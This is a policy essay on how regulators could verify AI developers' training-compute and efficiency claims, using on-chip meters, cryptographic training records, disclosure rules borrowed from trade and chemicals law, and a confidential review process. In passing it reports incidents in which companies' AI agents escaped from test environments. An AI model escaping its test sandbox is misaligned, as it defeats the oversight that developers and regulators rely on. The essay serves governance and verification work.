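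One proposed alternative, FlexHEG, places a second processor next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The second processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, keeps a count and signs it. The processor erases its secrets if somebody breaks the seal. Nobody has yet established how much this would slow the AI chip down. Another design spreads thousands of security blocks across the AI chip itself. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

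Estimates of when such meters could be ready vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could probably design and test one kind of FlexHEG device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips have the mechanism. But he classes on-chip meters among the mechanisms that lack working prototypes, so no frontier run has used one with the necessary security.

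Even a perfect count of a chip's operations does not show what they were used for. If a developer used the chip to answer users' questions during the day and to train a model at night, the reviewer would need a reliable log of the chip's jobs to work out how many operations went to training. The reviewer would also need a complete list of the developer's chips, because operations on chips without meters would not be counted.

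### Cryptographic proofs about training

A developer can also keep a record of training that it cannot rewrite later. At regular intervals it saves a snapshot of the model and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. It sends the reviewer the hashes of the snapshots and of the training data used between them. After the run, the reviewer picks some stretches of training at random, and the developer supplies their snapshots and data to a data centre that both sides trust. Staff there repeat the training from one snapshot to the next and check that they get the same result.

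Suppose the developer divides a run into 10,000 stretches and fakes 5 per cent of them. If the reviewer repeats 60 stretches, the chance of missing every fake is

0.95^60 ≈ 5 per cent

Repeating 60 stretches of the earlier invented run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be feasible, taking about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11 days on 1,000 of the same chips at the same utilisation. But if the stretches were chosen at random, a developer that faked a single one would escape detection more than 99 per cent of the time. A single faked stretch could be enough, because the developer could train the model elsewhere and swap in the improved version between two snapshots. The reviewer should therefore also repeat the stretches in which the model changed most, as Hengrui Jia and colleagues suggested when they introduced the idea in 2021.

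Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips round results and may add them in a different order. The reviewer therefore has to tolerate small differences, and other researchers have exploited that tolerance to forge records. Scher and Thiergart call the need for computers that both sides trust "a tall order". The staff would handle actual snapshots and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

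Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this exposure, because they prove mathematically that somebody carried out a calculation correctly and reveal nothing else about it. They don't require trusted chips or a shared data centre, and a reviewer can check one quickly, but producing one takes a huge amount of computation. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. Llama 3.1-405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters, and large models train for hundreds of thousands of steps or more. Ansari reports that Yonadav Shavit, who adapted training records for use by regulators, judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale. No developer has publicly produced either kind of proof for a frontier model.

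### Correct sums, true inputs and missing runs

A reviewer who relies on a compute figure has to believe that the developer calculated it correctly, used accurate data, and included every relevant run. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. For example, a developer might correctly add up accurate logs from nine runs but leave out a tenth.

| Method | Correct calculation | True inputs | Nothing left out |
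|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes, if the servers follow the rules | No | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if the chip's key is safe | No, unless the hardware also produced the data | No |
| Signed chip records | Yes, for each chip's count | Yes for the number of operations, no for their purpose | Only with a complete list of chips |
| Repeated training | Yes, with some chance of error | Partly, because the data must reproduce the snapshots | Only for steps in the declared run |
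| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Only that the inputs match the hashes | Only for steps in the declared run |

The last two methods offer some protection against omissions. If the record starts from a model with random parameters, the developer cannot leave out half of the training without creating a visible gap between the remaining snapshots. But the record does not cover the compute used to write synthetic data, generate attempts the developer later discarded, or train a larger model from which this one learned. It also does not show whether the developer has other models.

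To find an undeclared run, a reviewer has to start from the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", which works like the earlier electricity comparison but counts chip-hours. The reviewer verifies the data centre's register of jobs, for example by repeating some of them, and the developer shows that too few chip-hours remain for an undeclared run. As with electricity, a small remainder is enough for such a run. If each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed, a cluster of 20,000 chips could reach the EU's threshold with 1.6 per cent of its chip-hours in a year, and a cluster of 500,000 with 0.06 per cent.

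Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way to reduce the number of chips that need this scrutiny. Inspectors could divide some chips into groups of, say, 128 with very slow outside connections, so that they could answer users but not take part in a large training run. This would require only minor changes to existing technology. However, chips that can answer users can also write synthetic data and generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so a reviewer who counts that compute could not ignore them.

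Simpler checks are ready now. Besides using cloud companies' rental records, inspectors can visit data centres and count chips. Ansari cites software that recognised cooperative users' AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on developers who try to disguise their work. Engineers who know about a hidden run can also reveal it without any new hardware, and Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and protection for whistleblowers are likely to be effective.

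### Can any of these methods measure algorithmic efficiency?

None of them measures efficiency by counting operations alone, because efficiency compares two methods, and the comparison is useful only if the developer tested both fairly.

If a developer claims a fivefold saving in compute but tuned the old method so poorly that it used twice the compute it needed, the real saving is only 2.5-fold. Signed chip records would confirm the number of operations in both experiments, and secure hardware would confirm that the ratio between them was calculated correctly, but neither check would reveal that the claimed saving was double the real one.

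The review body can avoid this by designing the experiment itself. It could choose a published training recipe as the old method, tune it independently, and use it as the baseline for every developer. Each developer would then supply its new method as a sealed program, to be run in secure hardware or in a data centre that both sides trust. The body would set the compute budget and keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train on them. Only the scores and the amount of compute used would leave the secure hardware or data centre.

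This looks feasible at moderate scale. A server with eight of the chips in the earlier examples, at 40 per cent utilisation, could complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP in about 36 days. That is a thousand times the compute Patel and Han used for each model in their public experiment, but a thousandth of the EU's threshold. The body would need many such runs to tune the baseline and test several sizes, and therefore a few dozen servers.

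The experiment would still miss gains that appear only in much larger models, and Gundlach and colleagues think those gains account for most of the progress. It would also measure only the methods that developers choose to submit. If a developer withholds its best method, the result is a lower limit on how much efficiency has improved, and no proof about the submitted program can show how much higher the true figure is.

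## What should reviewers assume when developers withhold data?

If a compute cap falls as training becomes more efficient, a developer may keep its best method out of a test because evidence of fast progress would lower the cap. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell 12-fold last year. The cap should drop to about 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If developers persuade the review body that the fall was only threefold, the cap drops to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, four times as high as it should be.

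### Who gains from which mistake

Some companies, including large firms that want the rules to cover their smaller rivals, would prefer that reviewers overestimate how fast efficiency is improving. A developer with efficient methods and few chips might exaggerate the pace because a low cap would hardly affect it but would stop better-equipped rivals from making up for worse methods with more compute. Start-ups also advertise their efficiency to investors and customers, so they may exaggerate it without thinking about the threshold. Chip makers and cloud companies, whose records could help reviewers, have the opposite incentive because they would sell less if the cap fell.

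A developer can also have conflicting reasons to lie. Suppose it trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP but reports 9 × 10^24 to stay under the EU's threshold. If an older model needed 10^26 FLOP for the same test score, the real saving is fivefold, but the false figure makes it look 11-fold. That exaggerated saving gives the review body a reason to lower the threshold. Reviewers should therefore ask for total compute and efficiency comparisons together and check both against the same records, because a false figure that helps the developer in one may hurt it in the other.

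A developer that does not want to lie can simply say nothing, and the reviewer then has to decide what its silence means.

### Why silence might give a developer away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that a company with bad news cannot hide it by staying silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the reasoning. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that no silent firm has the best news, so the firm with the second-best news also discloses to avoid looking worse than it is. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the firm with the worst news has nothing to gain by disclosing, and the audience can infer its news from its silence.

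The argument requires that firms have the information, that the audience knows they have it, and that disclosure costs nothing. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, lists these as the assumptions behind the result. The audience must also be able to verify what a firm discloses, or every firm would claim to have the best news. It must be sceptical of silence, and each firm must benefit when the audience thinks better of it.

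Developers under a falling cap benefit from slow progress in reducing compute needs, because their limit then has less reason to fall. Suppose three developers all need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a certain capability this year, which is also the current limit. Over the next year, their compute needs will fall 3-fold, 6-fold and 12-fold. The reviewer sets a separate limit for each developer and assumes a 12-fold fall for any that withholds its data.

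| True fall in compute needed | Next year's limit if silent | Next year's limit if it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 12-fold | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |

The two slower developers disclose because doing so raises their limits. The fastest developer gains nothing by disclosing, but the reviewer already assumes the correct figure for it.

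Even if the reviewer started by assuming the average, a 7-fold fall, for every silent developer rather than the worst, the 3-fold and 6-fold developers would still do better by disclosing. Only the 12-fold developer would stay silent, and a reviewer who knew the three possible rates could work out that developer's rate.

### Where the argument breaks down

A compute cap usually applies to every developer, which changes the result. If the cap has to stop the most efficient developer, the reviewer must set it by the 12-fold fall. When the 3-fold developer discloses, the reviewer learns nothing about the other two, so the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP and the developer has given away information without gaining anything. Even if all three were slow, a single silent developer could keep the cap low for the others.

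The reviewer could instead average the three rates, using 12 for any developer that withholds its data. If only the 3-fold developer disclosed its rate, the average would fall from 12 to 9 and the common cap would rise from 1 × 10^24 to 1.33 × 10^24. That increase is one ninth of what the developer would gain under a separate limit. A cap based on an average would also be too high to stop the fastest developer.

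Reviewers need to know each developer's starting point as well as its rate of improvement. A developer that needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a given capability today and improves threefold in a year will need 3.3 × 10^23 next year. One that needs 10^25 for the same capability and improves 12-fold will need 8.3 × 10^23, so it will still be less efficient despite improving faster.

Reviewers may not learn more when more developers hold relevant data. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, one party's disclosure can, under some conditions, discourage another's, so adding informed parties can leave the audience worse off.

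Verification is an even harder problem, because no test can show that a developer doesn't have a better method. The developer with a 12-fold saving could submit last year's method, prove a threefold saving and ask for a limit of 4 × 10^24. A reviewer who strictly followed Grossman and Milgrom's logic would still assume a 12-fold saving, because proof of "at least threefold" doesn't rule it out. A developer whose best method really does save only threefold would then get no credit for its proof and would have little reason to provide it. A register of large comparisons would reduce this problem.

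Disclosure also has drawbacks, such as helping rivals. In the example with separate limits, suppose each developer would accept a limit up to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP lower to keep its records private. Disclosure raises the 3-fold developer's limit by 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so that developer discloses. It raises the 6-fold developer's limit by only 10^24 FLOP, so that developer withholds its records, and the reviewer treats it as twice as fast as it is.

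Developers may not know their own rate, either. Controlled comparisons at large scale are expensive, and a company that has never run them has no result to withhold. Suppose there are six developers, two at each of the three rates, and one of each pair has measured its progress. The measured 3-fold and 6-fold developers disclose their rates, but the measured 12-fold developer stays silent, as do the three that don't know theirs. Only two of the four silent developers are 12-fold, and the average for the group is 8.25. If the reviewer used that average, the developer that knew its rate was 12-fold would get a limit 45 per cent too high. Assuming 12-fold for all four would be unfair to the two slower developers, which are silent only because they have no measurement.

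ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents (models that act with some independence) are doing. The European Commission learned of some safety incidents from the press. If it had assumed that silent companies were hiding something, it would sometimes have been wrong.

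The theory also holds only if developers know what the reviewer wants. *Silence is Safest* takes its title from cases in which they do not. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a developer may reasonably say nothing if it cannot tell whether evidence of fast progress would raise or lower the threshold.

When developers withhold data, that is some evidence of fast progress, but it is usually too weak to justify assuming the worst. Regulators in trade and chemicals face the same difficulty, and they rely more on rules about missing data than on inferences about what the data would show.

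### Missing facts in trade disputes

A company dumps goods when it exports them for less than their normal value, usually their price at home. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, the importing country may charge an extra duty if dumping harms its own producers. The duty depends on prices and costs that the exporter knows and would often rather not reveal. An exporter that understates its dumping pays less duty, much as a developer that understates its efficiency gains may use more compute.

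The WTO's anti-dumping agreement, reproduced in *GATT 1994 Article VI*, protects information whose release would give a competitor a significant advantage. In return, Article 6.5 requires the company to supply a non-confidential summary with enough detail for "a reasonable understanding of the substance". In exceptional circumstances a company may say a summary is impossible, but it must explain why. If the authorities find a claim of confidentiality unjustified and the company refuses to release even a summary, they may disregard the information unless other sources show it is correct.

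An AI developer could write such a summary. It might say that a new training method matched the old one's scores with four to six times less compute, without explaining how the new method works. It would also name the benchmarks and give the size of the models and the amount of tuning for each method. Outsiders could then question the choice of benchmarks or whether the comparison was fair to the old method. The width of the range would need some negotiation, since a range of two to fifty times, even if accurate, would be too wide to be useful.

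If a company refuses to provide necessary information, fails to provide it within a reasonable time, or significantly impedes the investigation, Article 6.8 allows the authorities to decide on the "facts available", which can include figures from the domestic producers who complained. Annex II limits how the authorities may do this. They must tell the company in advance what they need and what will happen if it does not answer. They should not discard imperfect information from a company that has done its best. When they rely on secondary sources, they should use special care and, where practicable, check them against independent evidence such as price lists and customs records. Under the annex, a company that withholds information may end up with a worse result than if it had cooperated.

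Other provisions protect companies that did not cause the gap. Authorities must take account of the difficulties that small companies have in supplying data. When authorities examine only some exporters, they calculate a maximum duty for the others from the average of those examined, but Article 9.4 requires them to leave out margins based on facts available. One exporter's refusal therefore does not raise the duty for exporters that were not examined. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Mexico for using facts available to set a duty on American rice exporters that Mexico had not investigated.

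Trade authorities can set a separate duty for each exporter, but a review body with a single compute cap cannot penalize one developer for withholding data without penalizing them all. It could still follow the rest of the trade procedure by sending a precise request with a deadline and a warning, accepting imperfect records from developers who try to comply, and checking any public estimate it uses against another. Article 12.2.2 in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* also requires authorities to publish the facts and reasons behind a final duty while protecting confidential information. A review body that did the same would have to show which gaps in the data it had filled and what it had used to fill them.

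### No data, no market

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies have to supply data to enter the market, so the regulator does not have to guess. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its properties and hazards. Without a registration, it may not make or sell the substance in the EU. The more tonnes it handles, the more data it must provide, though it may omit some tests with a justification, for example that a test is technically impossible.

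The equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring developers to file compute records and efficiency comparisons before starting a training run above a certain size. Unlike a common cap, this rule would penalize only the developer that withholds data. It would also give developers a deadline they care about, since they want to start the run.

Under REACH, companies can also satisfy such a rule with poor data. The agency checks that each new registration is complete, but not whether its data are adequate. Later it examines only a share of the files more closely, at least a fifth under the current rules. An AI developer could similarly file complete forms based on badly tuned comparisons, and the run might be over by the time a reviewer noticed.

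The rule also would not apply to a university or small company that trains below the specified size, so a review body would still need a way to set the threshold with incomplete evidence.

### What the EU can do to a developer that refuses

The EU's AI Act relies on fines. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", or refuses access to a model for an evaluation. A company that honestly does not know its rate of progress has probably not broken this rule, unless it was negligent in not knowing.

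A developer with yearly turnover of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion. If it thought it had a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be at most €150 million. It might accept that risk for the right to train with four times as much compute. The Commission's ability to detect a false answer therefore matters more than the size of the fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission imposes these fines. The company gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The Commission may impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, and its own investigative steps can restart that period. It may also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false information. The long time limit and the power to reopen cases suit efficiency data, because a claim that looks reasonable today may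 look false once rivals publish their own results.

During such proceedings, the Commission may also demand a non-confidential version of each document and a short description of each redaction. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This rule is stricter than the WTO's, which allows an authority only to disregard the information, but it applies to proceedings over fines, not to a review of the threshold.

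As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under Article 101. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set, as Mondaq describes them, covered algorithmic efficiency. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies answered the safety questions, and that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments.

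Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission titled its requests "Simple request for information". In other parts of EU law, a company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act contains no such exception, although no court has yet tested it. Companies may also dispute what the Act covers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether it applies to models that escape during testing, and a developer could raise a similar objection to questions about internal efficiency experiments.

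An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges the EU to use its full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much compute they used. Without that capacity, the Commission can easily punish a developer for refusing to provide data, but not for reporting a plausible false figure.

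### Three possible defaults

Fining a developer does not supply the missing data, so the review body needs a default. It could keep the threshold as it is, or lower it using either the central public estimate or a cautious one. For example, an Epoch AI researcher guessed that the yearly gain is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the three defaults would then give thresholds of 10^25, 10^24 and 2 × 10^23 after one year.

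| True fall in compute needed | Keep 10^25 | Lower to 10^24 | Lower to 2 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 times too high | 3 times too low | 17 times too low |
| 10-fold | 10 times too high | Correct | 5 times too low |
| 50-fold | 50 times too high | 5 times too high | Correct |

Keeping the threshold is the default under both EU and Californian law. Companies can plan around a stable number, and a regulator that does not act on weak evidence is less likely to lose in court. For a threshold that tracks the leading models, a delay mostly means extra paperwork for developers no longer at the frontier. For a cap on danger, however, the default rewards developers for withholding data, because as a group they gain from every month they keep the review body from reaching a conclusion. Meanwhile, the error grows by a factor of g every year.

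Using the central estimate removes that veto. Anyone can check the calculation, because both the studies and the formula are public. But the published studies disagree so widely that the choice of central estimate can matter more than any data developers might add. Using the central estimate also biases disclosure. Under separate limits based on a tenfold fall, developers whose needs fell more slowly would come forward, while those whose needs fell faster would stay silent and benefit from the average. Even a well-chosen central estimate will often be too low, which is hard to accept if the cap is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

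A cautious estimate is safer in that respect, and resembles the substantial safety margin that Al Ramiah and colleagues want. It also gives developers as a group a reason to produce evidence, since they can raise the cap only by showing that progress has been slower than the estimate assumes. But it punishes firms for gaps they did not cause. A company may lack measurements because it could not afford them, or may be unable to share them because a supplier's contract forbids it. A company that has disclosed everything may still face a low cap because a competitor refused. A cap of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would also restrict a university with about 200 of the chips in the earlier examples, since the university could reach that total in a month.

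The cautious default can even reward a developer for withholding data. A company with very efficient methods and few chips might welcome a cap of 2 × 10^23 because its rivals need more compute than that, and it could bring about that cap by refusing to answer.

For a cap meant to limit danger, keeping the old number is the hardest of the three options to defend. The choice between the other two depends partly on why the data are missing. A review body could start with the central estimate and announce that it will switch to the cautious one after, say, six months if developers still withhold records they could reasonably supply. It would have to exempt gaps that developers had explained and could not fill. A developer that refused to supply records should lose permission for its own large runs, as under REACH, so that it could not lower the cap for everyone else by withholding data.

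## How could experts and governments review findings that rest on confidential data?

Even if developers give their records to a review body, it still has to convince experts and governments who cannot see the records. Neither of the two main international assessments of AI appears to have published rules for this.

### What the current AI panels do

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, not to collect new data. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which the members wrote in three months, states that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It adds that developers set their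 own risk thresholds, which nobody outside the company verifies.

The nearly 400 references include journal articles, preprints, news stories and company web pages. In describing its process, the panel mentions no procedure for confidential data and no outside review of drafts, though its members planned to consult external experts afterwards.

A week after the UN panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel warns about developers' self-assessment and then relies on it without explaining how it corrects for the source. They cite benchmark scores and the estimate of how fast AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks. These are not the clearest examples, because the panel took much of its benchmark data from Epoch AI and the estimate for agents appears to come from METR. Neither is a developer,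 although METR depends on developers for access.

According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, the UN panel's claims about the dangerous cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model rest on two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's related security project. The panel also cites the two Anthropic pages for its statement that developers' thresholds lack external verification.

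The panel does not appear to have answered these criticisms in public. In October, three of the critics returned to the subject in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), which listed the panel's "structural opacity" among four concerns.

Rules of procedure might have settled some of this. But governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the resolution that founded the UN's AI panel does not say how the panel should adopt such rules (Oweke, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The members have to write their own. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General told them they would establish their working methods within a few months (Guterres, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*), but they do not appear to have published any since.

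The panel may consult outside experts informally, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that Guterres had encouraged experts from frontier developers to engage with the panel. A developer's staff could therefore brief members privately, and no published rule covers how members should treat or disclose what they hear.

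The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report in 2023. Its 2024 notice about the report's procedures, also titled *International AI Safety Report*, promises openness, transparency and evidence-based evaluation, and allows authors to note dissenting views, but does not mention confidential data. Pouget and colleagues found in 2024 that the report had no mechanism for taking in proprietary data, and there is no sign that the 2026 edition added one. The January 2025 edition marked references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers could see which claims cited a company source.

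The two assessments are less independent of each other than they look. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 safety report for its claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

### A review in layers

A review body could borrow procedures from medicine, trade law, climate science and statistics. Most steps in the design below have precedents, but no existing body or published proposal appears to combine them.

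The body would publish its questions and methods before anyone sees the data. Its plan would state which capability and benchmarks count, which older method serves as the baseline, which jobs belong to a training run, and how to convert an estimate of g into a threshold. Anyone could comment on the plan and try its code on public data. Fixing these choices in advance would make later changes visible, as it does for the primary outcome of a drug trial. If the confidential records don't fit the plan, the body can change it, but it should publish the results under both versions.

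Next, a small team of cleared analysts would get access to the raw records. Six people might be enough if they include a statistician and an engineer who can read training logs. The analysts would ask each developer for a list of all its large comparisons of old and new methods, check a sample of the logs, and calculate g under several definitions. The team that reanalysed the air-pollution studies worked in much the same way.

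The analysts would then write a non-confidential summary, like those that trade authorities require. It would include the pooled estimate and its range, the number of developers, the size of the models, and what the analysts had to take on trust. A developer could ask them to remove a detail but not a finding, and somebody independent of both sides would decide whether to remove it. The analysts would explain in the summary what kind of information was missing and why.

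The body would open all public material to expert review, including the plan, the code, the summary and the threshold calculation. It would reply to each comment and publish both, as the IPCC does.

Some comments will raise questions that can be answered only from the raw records. A second cleared team, the checkers, would answer them, and none of its members would have worked on the original analysis. If a reviewer suspected that distilled models accounted for most of the gain, the checkers could repeat the calculation without those models and publish the new figure. AI Policy Lab (2025) proposed a similar division of labour in its submission on the design of the UN panel, with a separate scientific board for oversight and peer review.

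Answers to reviewers' questions can reveal a developer's confidential data. Suppose a reviewer learns that five developers' average gain is 8-fold, then asks for the average without developer A. If the answer is 7-fold, A's gain must be 5 × 8 − 4 × 7 = 12-fold. To prevent this, the checkers would have to consider all their answers together, round some, and refuse others.

Somebody has to keep the records in case anyone later claims there was an error. A central archive would attract thieves, so each developer could keep its own files for, say, five years and give the review body hashes of them, which would reveal any later change. Anyone could report a suspected error, and the checkers would investigate using the files.

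The process might take 22 weeks, with four for comments on the plan, eight for the analysis, six for open review, and four for answers and revisions. That is far quicker than an IPCC report, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it would still fall about 2.6-fold in that time. The body would therefore have to project its estimate to the date the threshold takes effect.

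A shortened review may be acceptable for an early warning, but it is risky for a compute threshold that determines who may train a model. The UN panel released its first thematic brief, on an incident at OpenAI, as an "advance unedited version", according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports.

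### Labelling the evidence

Each finding in a threshold review would carry one of three labels, so readers know who could check it. The findings in this table are invented.

| Finding | Label |
|---|---|
| A university's published model reached the test score with 10^24 FLOP | Public evidence |
| Four developers reduced the compute needed about 5-fold last year | Checked confidential data |
| A fifth developer reports a 2-fold gain but supplied no records | Unchecked claim |

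"Public evidence" has to mean evidence that outsiders can test. A compute total on a company's blog is still an unchecked claim if the facts behind it aren't public. A finding that depends on several pieces of evidence should take the label of the weakest piece it needs. For example, if the fifth developer's claim changed the pooled estimate, the whole estimate would become an unchecked claim, so the analysts should leave that developer out.

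If a developer loses the stored files, any finding that needs them should also be reclassified as an unchecked claim. This would warn reviewers, and it would give the developer a reason to look after its files, since the body could no longer rely on the finding.

Each finding also needs a statement of confidence, because the label does not show how likely the finding is to be true. Controlled comparisons that only six people have seen may give a better estimate of g than a public study with an interval of 1 to 50. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to use calibrated language of this kind and to present competing views where its members disagree. The panel's report instead presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point.

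Forecasts need a separate label because even perfect records describe only the past, and a threshold for next year depends on extrapolating from them. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Bengio distinguishing what scientists know about AI risks from what they have only "plausibly extrapolated".

The IPCC's rules still do not require the labels that the InterAcademy Council asked for. Labels are hard to adopt, perhaps because authors fear that readers will ignore labelled findings. For a compute threshold, the label is meant to help readers give less weight to evidence that no outsider can check.

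### The same estimate with and without confidential data

The review body should publish two estimates of efficiency gains, one based only on public evidence and one that also uses the confidential data. Governments could then see how much they are being asked to take on trust.

Take the Epoch AI researcher's guess of a 10-fold yearly gain, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, as the public estimate. Now suppose that the analysts study four developers' records and find a 5-fold gain, with an interval of 3 to 8.3. A common way to combine two such estimates is to average their logarithms and give more weight to the more precise one. If m is the base-10 logarithm of an estimate and w is half the width of its interval on the same scale, then

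combined m = (m₁/w₁² + m₂/w₂²) / (1/w₁² + 1/w₂²)

The public estimate has m = 1 and w = 0.70. The confidential estimate has m = 0.70 and w = 0.22, so it gets about ten times as much weight. The combined m is 0.73, a gain of about 5.3-fold. The table shows where each estimate would put a threshold now set at 10^25 FLOP, using either the central estimate or, for caution, the top of the interval.

| Evidence | Yearly gain | 80 per cent interval | Central threshold after one year | Cautious threshold after one year |
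|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Public and confidential | 5.3-fold | 3 to 9 | 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

Including the confidential data raises the central threshold by less than a factor of two but the cautious threshold by more than a factor of five, mainly because the data narrow the interval. A government that had agreed to a cautious cap would want to know that evidence it could not see had raised the cap by that much.

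The worry would be justified, because the formula assumes that both estimates are unbiased and that their errors are unrelated. If the four developers had kept their best methods out of the comparisons and the true gain was 20-fold, the correct threshold would be 5 × 10^23. The cautious cap based on public evidence alone would have been low enough, but the one based on both kinds of evidence would be 2.2 times too high, even if the analysts had made no mistake with the records they received.

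Governments could limit this damage by agreeing in advance how far confidential evidence may move a cap. Suppose it may at most triple the cautious public figure until outside evidence supports a further rise. The cap would then be 6 × 10^23, which is only 1.2 times the correct level if the true gain was 20-fold, but less than a third of it if the true gain was 5-fold. Whether the risk of setting the cap too low is acceptable depends on how dangerous the capability is.

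Publishing both rows also lets anyone calculate the developers' pooled 5-fold figure, so the body should check that this figure would be safe to publish alone.

### Rivals, and experts with ties to industry

Employees of rival developers should be welcome in the open review. They would see only public material at that stage, and they know better than most how a badly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. The body would publish each reviewer's employer beside their comments. The checkers would also need to watch for questions meant to extract a competitor's figures.

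A rival's employee should not join a cleared team, because an engineer who has seen a better training method cannot forget it. The European Commission (2025) says in its rules for the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act that experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The UN panel is less strict about independence. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind.

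UN panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, but Tucker and colleagues note that the report contained no individual declarations. Of the three other bodies they compare, the European Medicines Agency lets anyone search its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a committee review them. Public individual declarations make the most sense for teams cleared to see confidential data, because outsiders cannot check the evidence themselves and need another reason to trust the reviewers.

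Declaring a conflict does not remove it, and Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside. Donors can create conflicts too. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund support the UN panel, but the report gives no amounts or conditions. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after his outlet investigated the panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A threshold review could avoid part of this problem by pooling contributions so that no donor can tie its money to a particular finding, as Tucker and colleagues recommend for the UN.

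Strict rules on financial ties may leave too few experts. According to the UN panel, private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, so much of the relevant experience is in industry. If 50 people could judge a frontier developer's efficiency records and 40 of them had current financial ties to a developer, excluding those 40 would leave ten people, too few for two teams of six.

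Dividing the work by expertise would help. Auditors and data engineers can add up compute from logs without having worked on frontier AI. Judging whether a comparison was fair takes more specialised knowledge, which former employees could supply once they have sold their shares. They should not examine their former employer's records, since they may be judging their own work or their friends'. The body could also treat a past research grant as a weaker tie than a salary or shares, provided the expert declares it.

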